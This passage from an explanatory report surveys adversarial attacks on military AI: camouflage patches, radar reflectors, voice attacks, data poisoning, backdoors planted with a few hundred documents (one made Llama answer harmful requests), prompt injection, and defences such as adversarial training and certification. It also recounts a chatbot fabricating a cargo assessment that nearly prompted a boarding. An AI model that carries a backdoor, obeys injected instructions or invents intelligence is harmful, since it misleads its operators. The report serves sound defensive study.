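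Du and colleagues also tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. They had full access to the detector, and they computed the patches on hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park. Their result is still the strongest here on full-size vehicles, and it came from heights at which RAND's patches no longer had any effect.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report new digital tests in which a roof patch cut mean average precision from 56% to 6%, while a random patch cut it to 20%. Their table of outdoor results reproduces the Adelaide figures and cites them, so it should not be counted as a second outdoor experiment. Strips laid on the ground around the car worked better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes of viewpoint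 shift the strips relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

A patch that hides a vehicle from one detector can reveal where it is to another. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) describes 24 patches computed for drone images of cars, vans, trucks and buses. Most of them greatly reduced detection of the vehicles, but a detector trained to look for patches found most of them more easily than it found vehicles. The patch detector mostly missed two black-and-white patches because they looked unlike those it was trained on. An operator who adds a patch detector therefore has to anticipate new designs.

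### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The attack performed poorly in the most careful recent test. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours their printer could produce and computed a roof decal using only those. They first tested the decal in a simulated city, on 2,534 images of three vehicles that they had not used to compute it.

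The decal's success depended heavily on the type of model. Against one segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, it succeeded on 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40 metres and 4% from 50 to 63 metres. The rate also fell as the camera moved away from the vertical, reaching zero beyond 60°. Against four detectors, a plain decal of the same size caused between 1% and 5% of detections to fail, and the attack decal raised that rate by at most 2.6 percentage points.

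The researchers then printed the decal for two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that, scaled up, matched the simulated heights. None of 21 attempts hid a vehicle from the detector. Zero successes in $n$ independent attempts still leave room for a true success rate, with 95% confidence, of up to

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 21$ this is 13.3%. But the 21 pairs of photographs came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position are not fully independent. If each position counts as one attempt, the limit rises to about 35%. The decal did succeed once from closer than the simulated range. This fits the simulated trend, but it is a single case.

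Other recent work covers the whole vehicle with a computed pattern, so that part of it is visible from every side. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate in a physical test, which used an 18-centimetre 3D-printed car and projected scenery. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars. Tests on scale models reproduce the size of the pattern in the image, but not mud, glare, haze or a moving drone.

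In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested outdoors on a person instead of a vehicle. They printed a pattern in military colours on a shirt and trousers and had a drone film someone wearing them in various poses and at various distances. However, the study's main success rate, 93%, comes from digital images and applies to the detector the team computed the pattern for. Against other detectors, the pattern succeeded 40% to 96% of the time. The team also computed it only for cameras 2° to 18° above the horizontal, so it is better suited to fooling a low drone approaching from the side than one circling overhead.

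### Radar and voice

Cameras are only one of Blue's three sensors. Another is synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its path, which makes the image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The radar works at night, and its pulses can pass through vegetation or snow. Metal vehicles usually show up bright.

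Red can add echoes, though it can't paint a pattern that such a radar would detect. A corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles, sends pulses back towards the radar. A reflector a foot wide can return as much energy as an object of 500 square metres. Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors in radar images used to test a detector that locates and classifies ten types of military vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32% when each vehicle had a reflector at its centre, but stayed at 57% when the reflectors were placed at random in the scene. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score on such images rose to 56%.

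Retraining worked because the team knew what to look for. An operator who has never seen the attack would have to notice it first, though a cluster of very bright spots is suspicious and may prompt a check by a camera drone or a human analyst. The team did all of this in software. Red could also transmit false radar echoes, but these exploit the radar itself and can fool people as well as models, so Zhang and colleagues saw little reason to limit such a transmitter to fooling AI.

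For the radio receivers, the team tested software that recognises speakers by their voices. The team left out the interception of radar and other electronic signals, partly to keep the report unclassified. The software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A computed attack, which adds static too faint for people to notice, reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second in the recording, reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners can't hear, significantly reduced accuracy. Blue could respond by converting every recording to the same low rate before analysing it.

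The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, which its inventors designed against speech-to-text software. On that task, the team confirmed that the attack could succeed every time if the attacker fed the file directly into the software. In one example, a person heard "we plan on retreating" but the software transcribed "continue forward". The computed attack was also harder to spot. When the team plotted measurements of the recordings, the cruder changes formed clearly separate groups, while the computed one stayed closer to normal speech.

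The attack failed when the researchers sent clips over a radio, however, because the received audio contained so much static that the software couldn't transcribe even the unaltered ones. In another group's work, which Zhang and colleagues cite, an attack played through the air fooled speaker recognition 70% to 100% of the time without access to the model's internals. Such tests usually place the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. The RAND team still considered voice the area where computed attacks were closest to practical use.

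### Is a vehicle hidden if the detector misses it in most frames?

Zhang and colleagues also argued that a moving vehicle couldn't hide even with a patch that almost always worked. Suppose the attack succeeds on 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector then sees the vehicle with probability $p = 0.01$ in each frame, and the average wait for a sighting is

$$\frac{1}{30p} = \frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

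They wrote that this would be enough for a clever program to follow the vehicle. In a note, they say the figure assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

Results in neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent, because the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show the vehicle from almost the same angle in the same light. Suppose instead that the view changes enough to matter only once a second, so that the detector either finds the vehicle in all 30 frames of that second or misses it in all 30. It then has one independent 1% chance per second, and the average wait for a detection rises from 3.3 seconds to 100. The probability that the vehicle stays unseen for a full minute rises from $0.99^{1800}$, about one in 70 million, to $0.99^{60}$, about 55%.

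Published measurements suggest that failures cluster. In the Adelaide car park, the roof patch's effect varied greatly with the car and the light. It cut the blue car's score to 21% of normal in the shade, but the white car's only to 75% in the sun. In the tests on die-cast models, nearly all of the average fall in the detector's confidence came from one of the seven camera positions, where the fall was 0.150, compared with no more than about 0.011 at any other. Neither team measured how strongly one video frame predicts the next, which the calculation requires.

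Clustering also helps the operator. Tracking software often needs several consecutive sightings before it follows an object, which reduces false alarms. If frames were independent, as RAND assumed, the average wait would be more than five minutes for two consecutive sightings and over nine hours for three. With one-second clusters, the software would wait longer for its first sighting but would then get 30 in a row. RAND's average wait of 3.3 seconds for a single sighting is therefore useful only to a program that can link isolated sightings and tell them from false alarms.

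The argument still holds against the attacks researchers have measured, because those attacks succeed far less than 99% of the time. At the 69% success rate that Shrestha and colleagues found at the lowest simulated heights, the average wait for a detection would be about three seconds, even with one-second clusters. The argument fails if the outcome depends mostly on the vehicle and the light, since a well-hidden truck might then stay hidden for the whole flight. It also doesn't apply to a satellite that takes a single picture and moves on.

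### When a second sensor looks

A printed patch does not change a vehicle's radar echo or its radio traffic. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended sensor fusion, which combines readings from several kinds of sensor into one judgement. If three sensors each missed an object 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. Under a majority vote, in which at least two sensors must detect the object, it would be missed 2.8% of the time.

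Sensors can fail together, though. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, its software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. When it classed her as "other", it treated her as stationary. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. By RAND's count, two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among the sensors would have failed too.

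RAND proposes that the software keep a running record of every object and match each new reading to it, even when the label changes. A vehicle that radar has followed for ten minutes would then stay in the record even if it is mislabeled as a haystack in the camera image. Uber made a similar change after the accident, and according to the investigators, the new software would have prevented the collision.

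The RAND team did not build or attack a fused system, so its case for fusion rests on reasoning and on an accident in which nobody was trying to deceive the car. The reasoning is sound for hiding, because the attacker has to defeat each sensor by a different physical method. But the benefit shrinks when one sensor is already out. If three sensors decide by majority vote and cloud blocks the camera, the attacker has to defeat only one more. A small drone may also carry only a camera.

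### Which conditions decide the outcome?

The Adelaide and RAND teams put patches of similar size on the roofs of full-size vehicles and got very different results. The Adelaide cameras were two to three times closer, and Du and colleagues had computed their patches specifically to lower the detector's score for cars and had rehearsed on pictures of the same places. These differences occurred together, so the two experiments can't show how much each contributed.

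In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, distance alone reduced the success rate from 69% to 4%. The researchers also compared the general decal with decals computed separately for each of 24 images of vehicles seen from almost directly above, under the same limits on colour and size. The general decal succeeded on 42% of the images and the tailored ones on all of them. An attacker who knew exactly what the camera would see would therefore have a great advantage, but a vehicle's crew rarely knows this.

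An aircraft parked on its own airfield under a passing satellite comes closest to laboratory conditions. The attacker, who in this case is hiding the aircraft, can work out when the satellite will pass and at what angle. The aircraft has room for a large pattern, and the satellite takes few pictures. The attacker still needs a good substitute for the satellite operator's detector to design the pattern against, and the pattern would not affect a radar satellite. A truck on a road under a circling drone is much harder to hide this way, because the angle and distance keep changing and the drone may watch for an hour.

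An attack drone that steers itself into a truck is an intermediate case. It may have only a camera, and the patch grows larger in the image as the drone approaches. But if patches start to work only within about 30 metres, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover that distance in 1.5 seconds, and by then it may no longer matter whether the detector recognises the truck. In some of RAND's footage the drone swooped towards the Jeep, and Hartnett and colleagues found no frame there either in which the patches worked as intended.

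## Can the data behind a military model be corrupted?

An attacker can corrupt the material that a model learns from or looks up in use, whereas a patch or decal changes only what the camera captures. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, names three targets: training datasets, ready-made models that others build on, and the document collections that a system consults. INSS points out that propaganda works only on people who read it, while poisoned data can also affect people who see only a search result or recommendation based on it.

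### Poisoning the training data

To poison a training set, an attacker has to get altered examples into it. The Lieber Institute mentions two techniques, label flipping and clean-label attacks. In label flipping, the attacker gives pictures the wrong labels, for example by labelling a missile launcher "truck". This requires access to the operator's files or to the people who do the labelling. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the pictures, and the labels are correct. An army that paints red stars on its tanks in peacetime does this without using a computer, because the other side takes the photographs and labels them itself.

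The operator sees a model that trained normally and passed its test. Operators usually test on images held back from the same collection as the training images, so if the training images show red stars, the test images do too. The model scores well because the star is a reliable cue in both sets.

Even an uncorrupted test set can hide a narrow attack. Suppose a model labels 95% of all kinds of vehicle correctly, and 2% of the vehicles in the test are missile launchers. If the attacker then makes it miss every launcher, its accuracy becomes

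$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 0\% = 93.1\%$$

A loss of 1.9 percentage points could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. The operator would have to score each vehicle type separately to catch it. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, cites research in which poisoning 3% of the training data caused an 11% drop in accuracy, but an operator would be more likely to notice such a crude attack.

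### How many documents does it take to plant a backdoor?

Language models are more exposed than vehicle detectors, because developers train them largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that share would be roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).

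A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to corrupt a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

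Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was a model that wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

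where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the next token is, on average, as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. The team considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed.

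Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues note that larger models are trained on more clean text but also learn from fewer examples. A rare trigger probably also helps the attacker, because it hardly ever occurs in clean text, so that text doesn't train the model to respond to it differently.

The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but also tried other behaviours. It continued training an open model with 6.9 billion parameters so that the trigger made it switch from English to German. It also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data,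 even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor in Llama. Without the trigger, the poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one. Phrases similar to the trigger also mostly failed to activate the backdoor, so a tester who happened to try one would probably not have discovered it.

The experiment doesn't show that such an attack would work on a military system. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results don't establish ExecutiveGov's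 claim that 250 documents are enough for a model of any size. A useful military backdoor would also have to do something subtler than produce gibberish, such as play down reports about one particular brigade. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

### Can the operator find a backdoor?

An attacker who controls a model before the operator adopts it can plant a backdoor directly. The attacker might publish a useful free model, work for a contractor, or break into the site that distributes the model. The operator receives a file of weights, often without the training data, and the model does well on the test images because none of them contains the trigger. Searching for the trigger at random is impractical because even an 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares has $2^{64}$ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion.

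IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up its TrojAI programme to find such backdoors in finished models. It announced the programme in 2019, started work in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022 that also covered removing backdoors. Competing teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models hidden from the teams. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports over 16 such challenges. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's results and describes two main ways of detecting backdoors.

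Weight analysis looks for backdoors by searching a model's parameters for statistical oddities, without running the model on any input. It is quick and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the suspected effect. For an image classifier $f$, a common version searches for a small pattern $p$, and a mask $m$ marking which pixels it covers, that together turn any image $x$ into one chosen label $y_t$:

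$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} L\big(f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p\big),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the chosen label, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term penalises large masks. The tester repeats the search for every label. If most labels need a pattern covering a quarter of the image, but a dot in one corner is enough to produce "civilian bus", someone may have planted that dot. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew, although it takes far more computing power.

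This search is almost the same calculation that produces an adversarial patch, so it can also find patterns that nobody planted. The programme called these "natural trojans". They arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit them as effectively as planted ones. A detector's alarm therefore shows a weakness in the model but doesn't prove sabotage.

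Alarms also mean less when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If a share $q$ of all models has a backdoor, the probability that a flagged model really has one is

$$\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)}$$

In a competition where half the models have backdoors, a flagged model has a 90% chance of having one. If one downloaded model in a thousand has a backdoor, that chance is 0.9%, and an operator who discarded every flagged model would throw away more than a hundred clean models for each backdoored one.

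Reese and colleagues report that even when a backdoor is found, nobody can yet reliably remove it without damaging the model's normal performance, and that some of it may remain after an attempted repair. Detectors built for images often failed on language and needed a lot of rework. For large language models, the final report calls traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Even plain phrases are too numerous to check one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion three-word sequences, which would take about 4,000 years to test at a thousand a second.

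### Feeding false material to a system in use

An attacker can also corrupt the documents a model draws on, without altering the model itself. Many systems built on language models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the question. The model then writes an answer from them. OODA Loop's *information integrity is a national security must* describes a hypothetical state that publishes thousands of fake technical articles, studies and geopolitical analyses for these systems to retrieve. The software may accept many fakes that careful human readers might dismiss.

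The attacker only needs to publish false documents where the system searches. A handful may be enough if the subject is obscure, such as the cargo of one ship, because few genuine documents would outrank them in the search results. The operator still sees a fluent answer, perhaps with references. An accuracy test before deployment can't include documents that the attacker publishes afterwards, and the model may be working as intended when it summarises a false one.

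In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a document, image or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This works because a language model receives instructions and the material it processes in the same input, with no firm boundary between them. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account this way. A decision-support system that reads captured files or foreign websites is vulnerable to the same attack, because an enemy may have written the text.

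The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, shows that seeded material can reach chatbots outside the laboratory. According to ExecutiveGov, a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found popular chatbots citing web addresses associated with it. The citations suggest that the chatbots retrieved the pages through live search, though some of the material may also have entered their training data. A citation alone doesn't show that readers believed a page's claims, or even that the chatbot presented them as true, since it may have cited the page as an example of propaganda.

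The US military uses commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the platform within five months. Corrupted data that reaches the public chatbots could also reach some of these users, depending on which sources the military versions can search.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that what makes decision-support systems useful also exposes them to corrupted data. Armed forces control their own sensor readings and intelligence reports, but the systems generally work better with more data, so forces are under pressure to add commercial and publicly available material. Each added source gives an attacker another place to insert false data, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images easy to produce. The article also warns that an attacker who only wants to fool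 a targeting system may do much wider damage.

The first part of this argument seems sound, but mixing sources can also protect the operator. A forged shipping record is less convincing if an intercepted message contradicts it. This protection works only if someone can see which source supports which claim, and automation leaves fewer people to check. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes a US Army exercise in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, a common American decision-support system, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

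### The Chinese cargo ship

*The Data Is the Target* illustrates the danger with an incident in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their report rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. Other outlets relayed CNN's report without independently confirming it.

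In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The intelligence had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, then sent it out. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* adds that CNN's sources didn't make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

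Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, found that its contents had come from a chatbot, and called off the operation. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. *The Data Is the Target* says the supposed components were bound for Iran, a detail missing from these other accounts.

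The incident shows how people can pass on an AI system's error. It is not evidence that anyone can poison a military system, because the chatbot seems to have invented its conclusion and none of the accounts mentions enemy tampering. An analyst and several commanders passed on the false finding, partly because the finished report looked like any other. CNN's sources described similar earlier errors and said there was no common standard for checking AI output. If a planted document had led the chatbot to the same conclusion, the analyst and commanders could have passed it on in the same way. The false finding might have gone further, because the officials who checked the report would have found a source that appeared to support it.

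Intelligence services have always dealt with forgeries. Kunertova similarly argues that military AI adds no fundamentally new kind of cyber vulnerability, but that interference with data has more serious consequences once commanders depend on the systems.

### What stands in the attacker's way

There appears to be no public record of an enemy corrupting the data behind a military model in war. Military interest in the idea predates current systems. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps thesis, Strom (2021) urged the United States to invest in deceiving machine-learning systems and compared poisoning with adversarial examples, though only on simulated data. A successful operation might well stay secret, since the attacker has no reason to announce it and the victim may not know about it. An attacker would also face serious practical obstacles.

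Armed forces keep much of their data off the public web. An outsider can't upload pictures to a collection of classified satellite images, and would need an insider, a compromised supplier or control over what the satellite photographs. This separation protects less when the military fine-tunes a public model on its secret data, because the public model may already have a backdoor. It also fails if outsiders supply the secret data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often collect fine-tuning data through contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

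Even an attacker who plants data in the right place can't easily control what happens next. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* contrasts data poisoning with ordinary sabotage, such as contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, where the harm soon follows the act. Poisoned data may have no effect until a war years later. In the meantime, the operator has to collect the documents, keep them through filtering, preserve their effect through later training and give the resulting model to a unit that matters. If each step had an independent 50% chance, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. A backdoor also needs its trigger to appear at the right moment, and the attacker can't test it on the operator's model beforehand.

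False documents aimed at a system in use are easier to time, because a page may appear in an answer the day after it is published. But they are harder to hide, because anyone can read an open page, including journalists and the operator's own analysts. An operator who finds a false document can delete it from the collection without retraining the model.

Poisoned public data can also harm the attacker, whose own developers may train on the same web pages. The attacker can keep a list of the poisoned documents and filter them out, at least until others copy or paraphrase them, but bystanders have no such list. A backdoor with a secret trigger would rarely affect them, but false claims about a port or a medicine need no trigger and could mislead a shipping company or hospital that uses a public model trained on those pages.

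## How can a friendly model be hardened, and what does it cost?

The most studied way to harden a model is adversarial training. The operator attacks its own model while training it, and teaches it the right answers to the altered images. Mądry and colleagues framed this as a contest between a minimum and a maximum, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the same formula:

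$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $L$ is its loss, $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. In the inner part of the formula, the operator searches for the change $\delta$ to each image that raises the loss most within the budget, usually by projected gradient descent. In the outer part, it adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the altered images.

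The search slows training because the usual method takes ten attack steps for every weight update. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step takes nine times the normal computation, so retraining a model that used to take one night would take nine.

Hardening also requires more training pictures, which is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, and researchers now generate most of them by computer. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic pictures, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 60,000 photographs. Better synthetic pictures made models more robust. An operator with a few dozen photographs of a new foreign vehicle would struggle to build a good generator for it.

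### How much accuracy does hardening cost?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened models with ordinary models on unaltered pictures. The hardened models come from a public leaderboard, RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), whose newest entry dates from 2024. The table shows the most robust model on each of three photograph collections beside the most accurate ordinary one.

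| Collection and budget | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), 8 brightness levels | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8 levels | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4 levels | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the hardened model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, about thirteen times the ordinary model's 0.5%. Part of this gap comes from differences in the models' designs. When Bunzel compared hardened models only with ordinary ones of the same design, hardening lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

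*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites an unhardened network that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but none of the attacked ones.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose an attacker alters a share $a$ of the pictures, and the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. On the CIFAR-10 figures, the hardened model is right more often overall if

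$$93.6(1-a) + 75.3a > 99.5(1-a), \quad\text{so}\quad a > \frac{5.9}{5.9+75.3} \approx 7\%$$

The threshold is about 16% on the ImageNet figures. It would be higher if attacks on the ordinary model often failed, as RAND's printed patches did, and lower if the attacked vehicles mattered more than the rest. A surveillance drone that sees thousands of harmless trucks for every disguised one would probably do better with the ordinary model, but a missile seeker might not if its target is a warship whose crew has every reason to disguise it.

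If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a hardened model loses useful information because it learns to ignore faint, fragile patterns. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument that it is and later work arguing that it can be avoided. Only two of the 184 hardened models in the data beat a comparable ordinary model, each by about 0.4 points.

### How far can adversarial training go?

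Progress has been steady but slow. On RobustBench, the network that Mądry and colleagues published has 44% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The leader in late 2020 reached 66%, and the 2024 leader in Bunzel's comparison reached 75%.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results and projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time. The projection assumes 2024 methods, so a better training method could change it.

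People also scored only about 90% on attacked pictures, because the attack had changed some so much that the original label no longer fitted. The test was small, but it suggests that 75% should be judged against a ceiling of about 90% instead of 100%.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason for the difficulty. A small colour picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They sampled pictures that an ordinary network confidently labelled "cat", most of which look like noise to a person, and found that these varied in about 3,060 dimensions. By the same measure, photographs of real cats vary in about 10. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in nearly every dimension, and a photograph of a truck is never far from it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, but even the best were far from the figure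 for real photographs. The evidence is a correlation, supported by a proof for an artificial case, so shrinking the regions may not be enough to make a model robust.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the operator trained on. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the attacker could alter only 20 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels, but by any amount. A network hardened against small overall changes fell to about 10% accuracy under several such attacks. A network trained against few-pixel changes kept about 32% accuracy under the strongest attack.

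This matters for military models because a patch on a truck roof exceeds the usual budget. It changes a small area by as much as the printer allows and leaves the rest of the picture alone. To defend against patches, an operator has to include them in the inner search, as RAND did in effect when it retrained its radar detector on reflectors. The operator must also guess the patches' size and position, and repeat the training for each new type of attack.

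### What can be proved?

A model's score under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, since somebody may later find a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing gives a proof of robustness instead, though for a narrow case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to apply it to any classifier that copes well with random noise.

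The operator makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier $f$ on all of them and takes the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise $z$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The answer then can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is shorter than

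$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's values. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The proof uses the fact that altering the picture shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. The worst case is when the boundaries between labels are flat and perpendicular to the shift, because the runner-up label then catches up with the leading label after the smallest shift. In that case, a shift of length $r$ lowers the leading label's probability, measured in standard deviations on a normal curve, by $r/\sigma$ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, so the two are equal when $r = R$.

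Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ about −1.28, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0017$$

which is less than half of one brightness level out of 255. An attacker who concentrates the change can't even turn one colour value from 0 to 1, because that alone has length 1. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each of its 1,200 values by 0.5 has length 17, about 27 times the radius. The guarantee therefore says nothing about patches.

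The proof also slows the system. The operator has to estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, it takes 66 copies to be 99.9% sure that $p_A$ is at least 0.9. For video at 30 frames a second, that means running the model about 2,000 times a second, which may be too much for a small drone. Stronger noise extends the radius, but even noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ would hide a truck that is only a few pixels wide.

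Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), some later researchers extended the method to protect more in certain directions, and others proved limits on what smoothing can achieve.

A certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and a wrong answer can also be stable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the same calculation to attacks, rating an altered picture by the radius around it within which the smoothed model is certain to keep giving the wrong label.

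Researchers have designed separate certificates for patches. One approach moves a mask across the picture so that at least one position fully covers any patch up to a chosen size. If the model labels the picture correctly with every pair of positions masked, a simple rule for comparing its answers is sure to return that label, whatever the patch looks like. With 36 positions, checking a picture takes 666 runs of the model.

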